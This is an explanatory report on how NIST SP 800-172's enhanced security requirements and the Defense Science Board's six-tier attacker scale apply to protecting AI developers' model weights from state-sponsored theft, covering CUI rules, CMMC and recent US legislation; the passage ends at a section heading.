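# The attackers NIST SP 800-172 was written for, compared with top-tier state operations against AI developers

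## What SP 800-172 protects, and why AI developers are compared with it

NIST Special Publication 800-172 is a catalogue of security requirements that United States federal agencies can write into their contracts with companies, universities and other outside organizations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body inside the Department of Commerce, issued it in February 2021 to protect sensitive but unclassified government information from state-sponsored hackers, and replaced it with a revised edition in May 2026. The catalogue did not originate in concerns about AI, but it matters to AI developers because a foreign intelligence service might want to copy their trained models, and because Congress told the Pentagon in December 2025 to draw on NIST's publications when it writes security rules for the AI it buys.

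### Controlled unclassified information and the two catalogues

Federal agencies give much of their work to outside organizations, along with the information it involves. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), the first edition of SP 800-172, mentions contractors that run email services, process security clearances, provide cloud computing and develop satellites and weapons. Classified information is covered by separate rules. For other sensitive information, each agency had its own markings and handling rules until Executive Order 13556 created a single category, controlled unclassified information (CUI), in November 2010. The National Archives keeps a registry of the kinds of information that qualify, from people's names and Social Security numbers to critical defense information.

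Under the rule *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) in the Code of Federal Regulations, information is CUI only if the government, or someone acting for it, created or possesses it. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also require or permit agencies to control how people handle it.

SP 800-171, published in 2015, sets the baseline requirements for outside organizations that hold CUI. These mainly protect confidentiality, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that NIST did not design them for an advanced persistent threat (APT), its term for a well-resourced adversary that keeps coming back. SP 800-172 adds "enhanced" requirements for that adversary and extends protection to the information's integrity and availability. NIST says a 2018 hack that compromised sensitive information directly prompted the work.

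The CUI rule applies directly only to executive-branch agencies and reaches everyone else through contracts, grants, licenses and similar agreements, so publishing SP 800-172 did not by itself bind anyone. Before an agency can impose the enhanced requirements, it must decide that the CUI belongs to a critical program or a high value asset. It then chooses which requirements to apply, fills in values that NIST left blank, such as time limits, and puts the result into an agreement. Ron Ross, the first author, expected most organizations to leave out some of the requirements. The chosen requirements cover only the parts of a contractor's system that process, store or transmit the CUI, or that protect those parts. They do not apply to contractors that run a system on an agency's behalf, who must follow the rules for federal systems, or to holders of CUI for which another law already prescribes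 specific safeguards.

SP 800-172 lets agencies decide what is critical or of high value. For "critical program," it gives the example of the Defense Department's usage, which covers programs that make the military markedly more capable or keep an essential system useful for longer. For "high value asset," it refers to a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The term essentially means information or a system so important to the government that its theft, corruption or loss would do serious damage. The design data of a new submarine would probably fit the first label, and a large store of security-clearance files the second.

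Controlled unclassified information (CUI) needs extra protection when it belongs to a critical program or high value asset, because an advanced persistent threat is more likely to target it. SP 800-172 states that "the category of CUI itself does not require greater protection." Two engineering drawings, one for a truck part and one for a missile seeker, can therefore be in the same category of the CUI registry, but only the second would call for the enhanced requirements. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI. Developers can consider who wants their models when deciding how much protection the models need, whatever their legal label.

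The catalogue has had two final editions. The first, published in February 2021, contains 35 requirements. NIST released a draft of its successor on November 13, 2024, and a final public draft (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025) on September 29, 2025, and extended the comment period to January 16, 2026. Revision 3 (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) replaced the first edition in May 2026, under the same title. NIST skipped Revisions 1 and 2 so that the number would match the current edition of SP 800-171, though some lawyers call the 2021 text "Revision 2". The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), counts 80 additions, 12 withdrawals and 12 significant changes, so the catalogue has roughly tripled. Much of the new material concerns suppliers. The requirements still apply only when an agency selects and requires them.

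The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Defense Department's program for checking that contractors meet NIST's requirements. Its top level, Level 3, makes 24 of the 35 requirements from 2021 binding. In July 2026, after complaints about the cost to small firms, the department suspended the phase that would have brought in outside assessors that autumn. Until the department settles on a reform, it is relying on self-assessments against SP 800-171 and a few assessments of its own (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on November 18, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. A contractor needs Level 2 certification before it can seek Level 3, so the pause probably delays Level 3 too.

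Much of the testimony was about a more basic problem, which is that contractors often cannot tell which of their files are CUI. Agencies mark it inconsistently, so a firm ends up securing a whole package of data to protect a small part of it. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machining company, told the subcommittee that engineering drawings do not split neatly into sensitive and harmless pieces.

### Model weights as a target

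An AI developer can more easily identify what to guard. A trained model consists of a program of modest size and a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips and months of work. The weights hold the result, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

Model weights are also compact. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

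Someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to find the alloys, build the tooling and learn by trial and error whatever the drawings leave out, which can take years and may fail. A thief with a model's weights skips nearly all of this work. Running the model takes suitable chips and software, but far fewer chips than training it took, and the thief can start almost immediately. The thief can also train the model further, for instance to remove the refusals its developer built in.

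Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a finished model but not the ability to make the next one, because the weights do not show how the developer produced them. The stolen model also becomes outdated quickly when developers release new models every few months. A state that wants its own AI industry might gain more by stealing source code and training methods, and a defense that guards only the weights would leave those exposed.

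The hardest difference for a defender is where the object has to be kept. A contractor can keep a sensitive drawing on a few isolated machines, and SP 800-172 allows an organization to confine the enhanced requirements to a separate "security domain". The weights of a commercial model have to be in the memory of the machines that serve customers, often in several data centers, some of which belong to other companies. Researchers inside the firm also need access to them for testing and further training. The security domain is therefore large and busy, and it has at least an indirect connection to the public internet. The size of the weights does help the defender, because a terabyte is much more data than a drawing, and moving it out over a network takes time and produces traffic that someone might notice.

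### Whether the requirements reach AI developers

By default, the requirements in SP 800-172 do not apply to a model that a company trained for its own commercial purposes. They protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), and the federal definition of CUI excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems, unless it came from a federal agency or the organization created or holds it for one. Theft of such a model could still do more harm than the theft of most CUI.

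A model that a company builds for a government agency could qualify as CUI if some law or policy also calls for controls on it. A developer may also hold ordinary CUI, such as documents that an agency submits for the model to summarize. A contract could then impose the enhanced requirements on the machines that handle those documents, but those machines might be in a separate installation for government customers, far from where the company keeps its other copies of the weights. Copies on classified networks come under the rules for those networks instead. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and six other companies agreed to deployments on classified networks in May 2026.

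Otherwise a developer follows SP 800-172 because it chooses to, which NIST expressly permits, or because a contract obliges it to.

Contractual security requirements for AI may soon expand. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires and to require contractors to follow it. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), explicitly covers model weights, along with source code, training data and the methods behind the system. As far as feasible, the framework must draw on existing references, "including the NIST Special Publication 800 series", and build on existing Pentagon programs such as CMMC. This comes close to applying SP 800-172 to AI developers, although the section does not mention that publication.

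The framework's strictest requirements, for the AI systems attackers are most likely to want, must also give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for certain military and intelligence systems. NIST's standards apply to those systems only if the officials responsible for them agree. Congress seems to have concluded that requirements written for unclassified contractor data would not be enough for the most capable models, though it also told the Secretary to weigh the downsides of slowing AI development. It is hard to say how soon any of this will bind a developer. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that the section sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report to Congress by June 16, 2026, and that CMMC took years to get from statute to contracts.

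Other recent measures approach the theft of weights from different directions:

- Section 6601 of the same Act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes it.
- An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Participation is voluntary, and Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* notes that officials have yet to work out how they will safeguard the weights of participants.
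- The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, has a new contract clause for language models, effective October 19, 2026. It applies where government data goes into a model or comes out of it, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains. The data in its title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data", is thus the customer's.
- Illinois has gone further than any of these in one respect. From January 1, 2027 its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require large developers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, whether or not they sell to the government, according to Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

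An October 2026 bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would add reporting requirements for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose their security measures and who has access to their weights, certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours. As Vincent describes it, the bill pairs these requirements with voluntary guidance, so the Pentagon would learn more about a developer's defenses but might not be able to dictate them.

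A developer need not wait for any of this, since the catalogue is free and public. But the developer cannot learn from the 2021 text how strong an attacker the requirements would stop, because Ross and colleagues expressly decline to say which types of threat or attack scenario justify using them. The term "state-sponsored hackers" covers attackers ranging from a hired crew with borrowed tools to an intelligence service that can recruit an engineer or tamper with a server before delivery. The research organization RAND has divided this range into five classes with AI developers in mind.

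## How SP 800-172 defines its adversary and turns the definition into requirements

NIST describes the attacker it has in mind but gives no attack scenarios. The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 (Ross et al.) defines an APT as an adversary or group with enough expertise and resources to create its own opportunities, using several kinds of attack, "including cyber, physical, and deception". The requirements are all based on this definition, which leaves a lot unspecified.

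### The definition of an advanced persistent threat

The definition begins with expertise and resources. An older NIST version, which SP 800-172 repeats in a footnote, calls the expertise "sophisticated" and the resources "significant", and those adjectives are the only indication of scale. This adversary differs from an ordinary criminal in its ability to create opportunities. A criminal might scan the internet for companies that have not installed an update and attack whichever one it finds. An APT has already chosen its target and will keep studying it until it finds a way in or creates one.

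The kinds of attack are very broad. "Cyber" presumably covers malicious software and network attacks. "Physical" might mean anything from a stolen laptop to a data center break-in, and "deception" might mean anything from a forged email to an employee with a false identity.

An APT can have three objectives: to gain a foothold in an organization's systems and take information out, to undermine something important the organization does, or to get into position to do either later. At an AI developer, the first would include copying model weights, and the second would include tampering with a model during training. The third is probably the hardest to notice, because an intruder waiting for a better model might do nothing visible for months. A developer that finds no sign of theft therefore cannot conclude that no one is in its systems.

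The adversary is also persistent. It pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period, adapts to defenders' resistance, and is determined to maintain the contact it needs with the target. Blocking one attempt therefore does little to end the threat, and a measure that works this year may fail next year because the attacker has learned about it.

The definition gives no budget or team size, and an "extended period" could be three months or ten years. It does not rank adversaries or mention governments. Wiley Rein, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, associates APTs with states such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but a rich and patient criminal group would also fit the definition. The definition also does not specify whether the adversary finds unknown software flaws for itself or can alter a chip before delivery.

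The term APT covers both a hired crew and a large intelligence service, and a defense that would wear out the crew might barely slow the service. This vagueness does less harm in the setting NIST was writing for, because the agency that picks the requirements can consult government intelligence about who is after its program. An AI developer that adopts the catalogue voluntarily has to decide without such an agency's help which APT it is defending against.

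### From the definition to the requirements

SP 800-172 starts from four "fundamental" assumptions. Two are that the legal requirements for protecting CUI and the safeguards for it are the same whether an agency or a contractor holds the information. A third is that a loss of CUI does at least moderate damage on the government's scale of low, moderate and high, where moderate means a serious adverse effect and high means a severe or catastrophic one. The last is that CUI tied to a critical program or high value asset needs more protection because it attracts APTs. The assumptions therefore address how likely an attack is, but not how strong it would be.

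SP 800-172 assumes that contractors may already have measures that satisfy a requirement and that they may hire outside providers. If they lack the staff or structure to meet a requirement, they may substitute an equally effective measure.

NIST then took the requirements from SP 800-53, its much larger catalogue of security controls for federal systems, so SP 800-172 is mostly a selection of existing measures reworded for contractors. One advantage is that agencies and their suppliers already have experience with these controls. But SP 800-53 is a general catalogue, and it might not include measures needed only against the most capable intelligence services.

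SP 800-172 links its requirements to actual attacks in a single footnote, which says they were developed to help address the threats in the Technical Cyber Threat Framework. That framework, published by the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, gives defenders a common vocabulary for what attackers do, arranged by stage from early preparation to the final effect. It classifies actions and does not measure skill, so a clumsy fake email and a brilliant one would get the same label. The September 2025 draft of Revision 3 has no such footnote in the corresponding passage. Its note to reviewers instead cites recent threat intelligence and data from real attacks as grounds for the new requirements.

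NIST sorts the requirements by three protection strategies:

- Penetration-resistant architecture uses technology and procedures to give an attacker fewer chances to get in and stay in. One requirement of this kind bars a device from the network unless the organization knows it and has checked its configuration.
- Damage-limiting operations are the measures by which staff detect a successful break-in and restrict its effects. A security operations center, where analysts watch the organization's systems, belongs here.
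- Cyber resiliency is the ability to keep working during an attack, recover from it and adapt. The 2021 edition adds "survivability" to the name. Keeping a trusted copy of approved software, from which staff can rebuild a damaged system, contributes to this.

The second and third strategies address the possibility that the APT gets in despite an organization's best protection. Defenders then need ways to find, confuse and obstruct it. SP 800-172 advises choosing requirements from all three strategies, because choosing from only one could leave the response unbalanced.

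This advice is sensible for most organizations, but it fits the theft of model weights less well. A company can restore a sabotaged system from a clean copy or a service after an outage, but it cannot take back a file that someone has copied. Measures to limit the damage therefore have to work before the weights are fully copied, and resilience afterwards mainly helps the company keep operating.

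Each requirement also has labels for its expected effects on the adversary. NIST lists five broad effects and divides them into fifteen narrower ones. The examples below come from the 2025 draft.

| Effect | Narrower effects | Result for the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Deter, divert, deceive | Gives up, or goes after the wrong thing | The defender plants false information about its security spending, and the attacker prepares for protections that do not exist |
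| Preclude | Expunge, preempt, negate | The attack has no impact | The defender reloads critical software from a clean copy at random intervals, which deletes anything an intruder implanted |
| Impede | Contain, degrade, delay, exert | The attack is slower, narrower or more expensive | The defender runs several operating systems, so malware written for one cannot compromise every machine |
| Limit | Shorten, reduce | The damage is smaller or ends sooner | The defender restores corrupted resources from older, clean versions |
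| Expose | Detect, scrutinize, reveal | Loses the advantage of stealth | The defender hides markers in its files and moves its sensors around the exits from the network |

Ross and colleagues caution that none of these effects is complete, even those whose names suggest it, such as "negate". Each effect also applies only to a particular event, although repeated successes might add up to a larger effect.

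The labels don't specify amounts, which matters because the definition doesn't specify the attacker's budget. "Exert" means that the attacker has to spend more effort or resources, but how much more is enough depends entirely on what the attacker has. In the draft's example, better defenses force an attacker to use methods that it was saving for more valuable targets. A foreign service might well use those methods only reluctantly to read a subcontractor's drawings, but the weights of a leading AI model may be the kind of target it was saving them for.

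### One requirement from start to finish

Ross and colleagues illustrate the format with the "Decoys" requirement (03.13.08E in the 2025 draft), which is short and shows the whole sequence.

SP 800-172 assumes that an APT will sometimes get in. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has to look around, and the defender can take advantage of this. NIST therefore includes deception among nine elements it considers essential to addressing the APT. Under the corresponding requirement, based on control SC-26 in SP 800-53, an organization must set up components whose only purpose is to be attacked, so that defenders can detect, deflect and study the attack.

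In the discussion that follows, NIST explains that decoys need some isolation, or malicious code that lands in one might spread to real systems. This advice is not part of the requirement, because NIST calls its discussion sections informative, meaning they add no obligations.

SP 800-172 labels its "Decoys" requirement as supporting damage-limiting operations and cyber resiliency, and lists its effects as "expose (detect)" and "limit (reduce)". NIST also notes that it does not strengthen any particular baseline requirement. An agency that wants decoys puts the requirement into a contract, and the contractor decides how to build them.

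An AI developer might name a large file after an unreleased model, place it on a server where nobody has any reason to open it, and set an alarm for any attempt to read it. This could work quite well against an outsider exploring the network, even a skilled one. It would do nothing against an engineer who knows where the real weights are, or an outsider whom such an engineer had briefed. The labels are the same in all of these cases because they describe what a measure can do to some attacker. A developer still has to work out whether the measure would work against the attacker it worries about.

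Many requirements, unlike the one on decoys, have blanks to fill in. The 2021 edition requires a security operations center that operates for a period the agency specifies. It mentions that some centers run around the clock, but a contract could specify office hours and the contractor would comply. The same edition requires an incident response team that the organization can deploy within a set time. NIST gives no values for any of these blanks. The 2025 draft adds that where no agency sets a value, the contractor must choose one.

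That last rule may be unavoidable, since an incomplete requirement is useless. But two organizations can claim to meet the same requirement while one responds to an intrusion in an hour and the other in three days. An AI developer that adopts the catalogue on its own fills in every blank, so an outsider would learn fairly little from its statement that it follows SP 800-172 without also seeing the values it chose.

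### Gaps in the 2021 edition

In a bulletin, NIST describes the baseline requirements as "not designed to fully address high-end threats, such as the APT". These ordinary precautions still slow a capable attacker somewhat, but protection designed specifically for the APT has to come from the enhanced requirements.

In 2021, four of the catalogue's 14 families, or subject areas, had no enhanced requirements: audit and accountability, maintenance, media protection, and physical protection. The gap in physical protection is the most surprising, because "physical" is one of the three kinds of attack in the definition. Contractors still had to meet the baseline's physical requirements, but NIST did not design the baseline for this adversary. Enhanced requirements in other families address physical protection only briefly. For instance, the discussion of equipment inventories suggests recording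 each machine's location.

SP 800-172 states in a footnote that the four families have no enhanced requirements "at this time", but gives no reason. Two requirements do address deception, through training against social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and the suggested exercises include unannounced attempts to fool staff. Two more cover personnel vetting. Most of the rest deal with computers and networks.

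The 2021 edition added no requirements to the audit family, a gap that also mattered against a patient attacker. Investigators depend on audit records, the logs of who did what on a system, to reconstruct an intrusion that began months earlier. An intruder with enough access may try to delete these logs, and the baseline gives them some protection.

The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 also leaves contractors to work out how to meet the requirements, unless an agency supplies guidance. It acknowledges that some requirements may be too difficult or expensive for an organization to meet internally, and suggests buying services such as monitoring and incident response. This is probably the only realistic course for a small contractor, but it gives an outside company a view into the protected systems, and an APT might then attack that company instead. SP 800-172 partly accounts for this risk by applying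 the enhanced requirements to outside services that handle the CUI or help to protect it.

### What Revision 3 changed

The 2025 draft hardly changes the definition of the adversary. It adds that an APT "extends" the footholds it establishes and tries to avoid detection. Both additions describe what investigators commonly find after long intrusions, where the attacker enters through one machine and moves quietly to others. The definition still gives no budget, time span or ranking for the adversary, and the draft still has no attack scenarios.

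The list of requirements changed a great deal. Wiley Rein's figures for additions and withdrawals imply that the final text has 103 requirements, one more than the 102 active requirements in the 2025 draft. ComplianceForge's *NIST SP 800-172 Compliance Resource Center* gives the total as 115, which would fit if the company also counted the 12 withdrawn entries.

The three new families are planning, system and services acquisition, and supply chain risk management. NIST left planning and acquisition out of the 2021 edition because the baseline didn't include them either. The table compares the 2021 edition with the 2025 draft.

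| Family | 2021 edition | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 3 | 16 |
| Awareness and training | 2 | 4 |
| Audit and accountability | 0 | 4 |
| Configuration management | 3 | 7 |
| Identification and authentication | 3 | 7 |
| Incident response | 2 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 0 | 1 |
| Media protection | 0 | 4 |
| Personnel security | 2 | 2 |
| Physical protection | 0 | 2 |
| Risk assessment | 7 | 8 |
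| Security assessment and monitoring | 1 | 4 |
| System and communications protection | 5 | 16 |
| System and information integrity | 7 | 14 |
| Planning | none | 3 |
| System and services acquisition | none | 1 |
| Supply chain risk management | none | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 102 |

Every family now has at least one requirement. Physical protection, which previously had none, has two, one on intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment and the other on controlling the delivery and removal of system components. But the growth is overwhelmingly in measures for computers and networks. Access control, system and communications protection, and system and information integrity together have 46 of the 102 requirements.

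The audit family gained four requirements. Under these, an organization keeps its logs on a physically separate system and needs two people to approve moving or deleting them. This makes it harder for an intruder who has taken over one administrator's account to erase the evidence.

Not all of the additions are specific to a highly capable adversary. NIST marks how each requirement in the draft relates to the baseline, SP 800-171. Just over half, 54, strengthen existing SP 800-171 requirements. Another 17 are controls that NIST normally expects of moderately sensitive federal systems but had left out of SP 800-171, including input validation (checking data before a program acts on it) and protection against attacks that flood a service with traffic. A competent company would want these 17 even if no APT targeted it. The remaining 31 have no direct counterpart in the baseline and include most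 of the unusual measures, such as decoys, hidden markers in files, and moving data between storage locations at random times.

The 12 withdrawals are less of a loss than they appear. Ross and colleagues explain that the withdrawn requirements are either no longer relevant or covered by others. For example, the draft replaces the two supply chain requirements of 2021 with a whole family on the subject. It also replaces both of the old personnel requirements, including enhanced screening, with two different ones.

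NIST describes Revision 3 as an expansion to integrity and availability, which mean keeping information correct and accessible. The body of the 2021 edition (Ross et al.) already included both alongside confidentiality, but its abstract mentions only confidentiality, and Petronella Tech's *NIST SP 800-172 Revision 3 Final* (2026) takes that to be the old edition's whole scope. Revision 3 adds more requirements that serve integrity and availability, including tests of backups and checks that nobody has altered software. For an AI developer, these are more relevant to sabotage than to theft.

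The final 2026 edition has the same 17 families and three strategies as the draft, according to Petronella Tech. In announcing it, NIST highlights access controls, network segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest), asset management and supply chain security.

### What remains in a Pentagon contract

The Defense Department's selection for CMMC Level 3 shows how much of the catalogue can drop out before it reaches a contract. The CMMC rule, at section 170.14 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, omits eleven of the 35 requirements of 2021:

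- approval by two people for critical or sensitive operations
- automated management of passwords on systems that cannot use stronger methods
- enhanced screening of personnel
- diversity among system components, so that one piece of malware cannot affect them all
- changes that make systems less predictable to an attacker
- deception
- moving functions or resources between locations
- ongoing monitoring of systems for anomalous behavior
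- refreshing systems from a known, trusted state
- regular reviews of stored data to remove CUI that nobody needs any more
- verification that critical software and hardware work correctly

Some of these omissions matter less than others. For example, the baseline already includes monitoring for attacks, and Level 3 keeps requirements for a security operations center and for threat hunting, which means searching one's own systems for intruders that automated defenses missed. Level 3 also keeps all seven risk assessment requirements and the one on penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the organization's systems.

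The cuts fall most heavily on the measures that distinguish the catalogue from ordinary good practice. Level 3 keeps only one of the five 2021 requirements on system and communications protection, the one on isolating systems. Two-person approval, refreshing systems and deception are among the nine elements that Ross and colleagues call essential to addressing the APT, but Level 3 includes none of the requirements devoted to them. Practical difficulties may explain the omissions. Several of the omitted measures would force a contractor to redesign systems that already work, and an assessor would find it hard to judge whether a network was unpredictable enough. NIST still seems to consider most of the measures worthwhile, since the 2025 draft keeps eight of the eleven.

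The selection also determines which edition applies. When NIST published Revision 3, CMMC still used the requirements of February 2021, and Wiley Rein reports that the department intends to update them through further rulemaking. Until it does, a contractor seeking Level 3 works from an edition NIST has replaced. The 2025 draft lists nine of the department's 24 requirements as withdrawn, although newer requirements address some of the same subjects.

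Other agencies can put Revision 3 into their contracts now. For a Level 3 contractor, the 80 additions are optional unless a contract requires them. Both physical protection requirements are among those additions, so the Pentagon's highest certification level still has no enhanced requirement in that family.

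## The Defense Science Board's six attacker tiers as a yardstick

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) sorts attackers into six tiers, from people who run other people's malicious software to states that can turn all their military and intelligence services on a target. It also assesses how well defenses can hold at each tier. The Pentagon received the report eight years before SP 800-172 appeared, but NIST's definition of an APT includes no such ranking.

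The board is a federal advisory committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. In May 2011 Deputy Secretary William Lynn asked it how to make military systems more resilient to cyberattack and how to measure that resilience. A task force of 24 people worked for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings from officials, companies, national laboratories and universities. James Gosler of Sandia National Laboratory and Lewis Von Thaer of General Dynamics chaired it, and other members came from Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Google, IBM and Cornell. The task force's conclusions do not necessarily represent the department's position. It also prepared classified versions of its report, so readers of the public text cannot check some of its judgments about the top tiers.

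### The six tiers

| Tier | Who the attackers are and what they can do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| I | People who rely on others for their malicious code, their means of delivering it and their plan of attack | Phishing, meaning malicious code in an email from an unknown sender |
| II | More experienced attackers who build their own tools, but only for publicly known vulnerabilities | Spear-phishing, where the email seems to come from someone the victim knows |
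| III | Attackers who look for unknown ways in and can hide deep inside an operating system | Theft of executives' data for sale to other criminals |
| IV | Well-funded professional teams, state or criminal, that discover new vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them | Flame, a highly complex virus that came to light in 2012 |
| V | States that create vulnerabilities by influencing commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery | Altered hardware that ends up in the target's systems |
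| VI | States that combine hacking with all their other military and intelligence capabilities, including spies and close access, and can do so at scale | The bugs that Soviet intelligence hid in typewriters at American diplomatic missions |

The Defense Science Board also assigns each tier a nominal investment, roughly what an attacker has to spend to operate at that level. For Tiers V and VI, this is billions of dollars over several years. At the low end, ready-made attack kits sold for $40 to $4,000 at the time. The number of attackers falls as the required spending rises. The board thought only a few countries had reached the top two tiers, and named the United States, China and Russia as examples.

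### Known, discovered and created vulnerabilities

The six tiers form three pairs, which differ in where the attacker's way in comes from.

Attackers in Tiers I and II use vulnerabilities that are already public. Defenders can learn of them too, and the vendor has often published a fix, so protection depends largely on diligence. The Defense Science Board found that most successful attacks on Pentagon networks resulted from human error or outdated software.

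Attackers in Tiers III and IV can discover new vulnerabilities, which are mistakes by a programmer or designer that the product's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. There is nearly always another to find. By 2013 commercial operating systems had nearly 50 million lines of code and complex chips had more than 2 billion transistors, and the board estimated that fully testing a single system would take years. Tier IV differs from Tier III mainly in having larger and better organized teams.

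Attackers in Tiers V and VI can create vulnerabilities where none existed. They might alter a chip before delivery or blackmail an employee into leaving a way in. Even if a company fixed every accidental flaw in its systems, these attackers could still add new ones.

The top two tiers differ partly in method, since a Tier V state works through products and a Tier VI state also uses people and physical access. But the board puts at least as much weight on scale. It says Tier VI methods could penetrate almost any target given enough time, but that each operation is slow and expensive. A Tier VI state stands out because it has enough money, people and equipment to run many of them at once.

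A small state might bribe one engineer at an AI company. Bribery of this kind is a Tier VI method, but using it would not make the state a Tier VI attacker, and if the engineer went to the police, the attempt would probably be over. A Tier VI service could approach several engineers while also trying to compromise a supplier and a data center, and it would need only one of these efforts to succeed. A defender who has stopped one attempt by such a service should therefore assume that others are under way.

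### Where the two NIST catalogues fall on the scale

Any placement of NIST's requirements on the board's scale is an inference from what the requirements do.

The baseline requirements of SP 800-171 are best suited to defending against Tier I and II attackers. They are largely ordinary precautions, which work well against attacks that defenders already understand.

The enhanced requirements of SP 800-172 mostly fit Tiers III and IV. Many of them, including network segmentation and decoys, can work even when nobody knows which flaw the attacker used to get in. The Defense Science Board recommended several of the same measures against low- and mid-tier attackers, including segmentation, continuous monitoring, hunting for intruders and restoring systems to a trusted state. It also rated types of commercial security product by the tiers they address. It rated automated updating and configuration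 of servers at Tiers I and II. Large-scale log analysis, real-time network traffic analysis and close control over who can read a document reached Tier IV, the highest rating any product got.

CMMC Level 3, which omits deception and the refreshing of systems from a trusted copy, probably belongs toward the lower end of the range.

NIST's definition of the adversary extends further up the scale than its requirements do. The definition describes an attacker that creates its own opportunities by cyber, physical and deceptive means, which sounds much like Tier VI. Some enhanced requirements, such as those on supply chains, equipment deliveries and two-person approval, address the methods of the top tiers, but they may not stop a state that is very good at those methods.

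The requirement to refresh systems from a trusted copy works only if that copy is clean. The board warns that a patient adversary can plant an implant in a system early and wait for routine updates to carry it into the trusted copy, or "gold copy." Restoring the system from that copy then reinstalls the implant. If the attacker altered the hardware, reloading the software may not help at all.

The scale also measures attackers much better than defenses. The task force spent months looking for a way to determine or predict how secure a system is, and found none in business, academia or government. It advised the Pentagon against requiring that a system be "protected against a Tier III-IV threat," because testers would then have to certify the system against vulnerabilities that nobody had discovered. No test could confirm an AI developer's claim to be secure against Tier IV, but the developer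 could make the weaker claim that it had adopted measures aimed at Tier IV.

### How far the board thought defenses could hold

The Defense Science Board concluded that defenses can hold against Tiers I and II "when properly executed," but this is harder than it sounds. Teams the Pentagon employed to test its own networks got in almost every time using tools from the internet. At one technology organization, the chief information officer sent about 2,000 employees a fake email about an error in their tax records, and almost half clicked the link.

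The board thought that defending against known vulnerabilities was not enough against Tier III and IV attackers. An organization also has to detect break-ins, contain them and keep essential functions running. SP 800-172 later took much the same approach with its strategies of damage limitation and resiliency.

The board thought it impossible to defend fully against Tiers V and VI. It described risk as a product of the threat (what the adversary intends and can do), the system's vulnerabilities, and the consequences of losing the system, and it found no credible way to reduce any of the three to zero. Better defenses mainly reduce vulnerabilities, so the board also wanted the Pentagon to weaken adversaries' intent to attack through deterrence and to make the consequences survivable by keeping a small, heavily protected core of forces.

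This core would contain the nuclear forces and a limited selection of conventional ones. For example, the Pentagon might designate 20 bombers by tail number, from a fleet of hundreds, and keep them permanently apart from the rest, with no shared missions or networks. Without the benefits of connection, they would be slightly less capable in normal times, but they would be much more capable under cyberattack. The task force roughly estimated that protecting the nuclear and selected conventional forces would cost more than $500 million a year and take three to five years, while better defenses against the low and middle tiers would cost less than $50 million a year and take up to 18 months. It considered protecting everything to the highest level neither feasible nor affordable.

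An AI developer can only partly borrow the idea of a protected core. The 20 bombers are meant to be available, so they are useful even if an attacker disables all the others, but model weights have to stay secret. If a developer locks one copy in an isolated vault and leaves ten others on ordinary servers, a thief will take one of the ten and get the same weights. The core therefore has to contain every copy of a given model, including those that serve customers. A developer could still protect its newest unreleased model much more strictly than the models it already sells, though this would be less convenient for its researchers.

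### Whether deterrence protects a private company

The Defense Science Board described deterrence as resting on military power that can defeat an attack, or survive it and then threaten something the adversary values. It envisioned responses ranging from offensive cyber operations and protected conventional weapons up to nuclear weapons. It expected deterrence to work because the few states in Tiers V and VI have much to lose, and because it was confident that the United States could identify who was behind an attack that threatened the country's existence.

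Little of this applies to the theft of model weights. A threat to bomb a country for copying a file would hardly be credible. The board expected attribution to succeed mainly against massive or prolonged attacks, which leave clues, and acknowledged that tracing an isolated attack can be slow and difficult. A theft of weights might be a single quiet operation that the victim never notices. A company also has no armed forces, so it has to rely on a government that may have other priorities in its dealings with the attacking state.

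The board wrote that, up to 2013, the United States had sometimes detected or deflected foreign intruders but had "almost never deterred" them. Defense contractors, which are private companies backed by a powerful government, had suffered what it called staggering losses of design information.

Milder penalties, such as sanctions, criminal charges or limits on trade, are more believable. The board's later *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence*, based on a two-year study that Gosler also co-chaired, took a broader view of what to deter, covering "costly cyber intrusions" as well as the full range of cyberattacks. A government that regarded a leading AI model as a strategic asset might also react more strongly to its theft than to the loss of a contractor's drawings. But the developer doesn't control that reaction, and it would be unwise to spend less on security in the hope of a strong one.

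### Whether ordinary defenses are pointless against a Tier VI state

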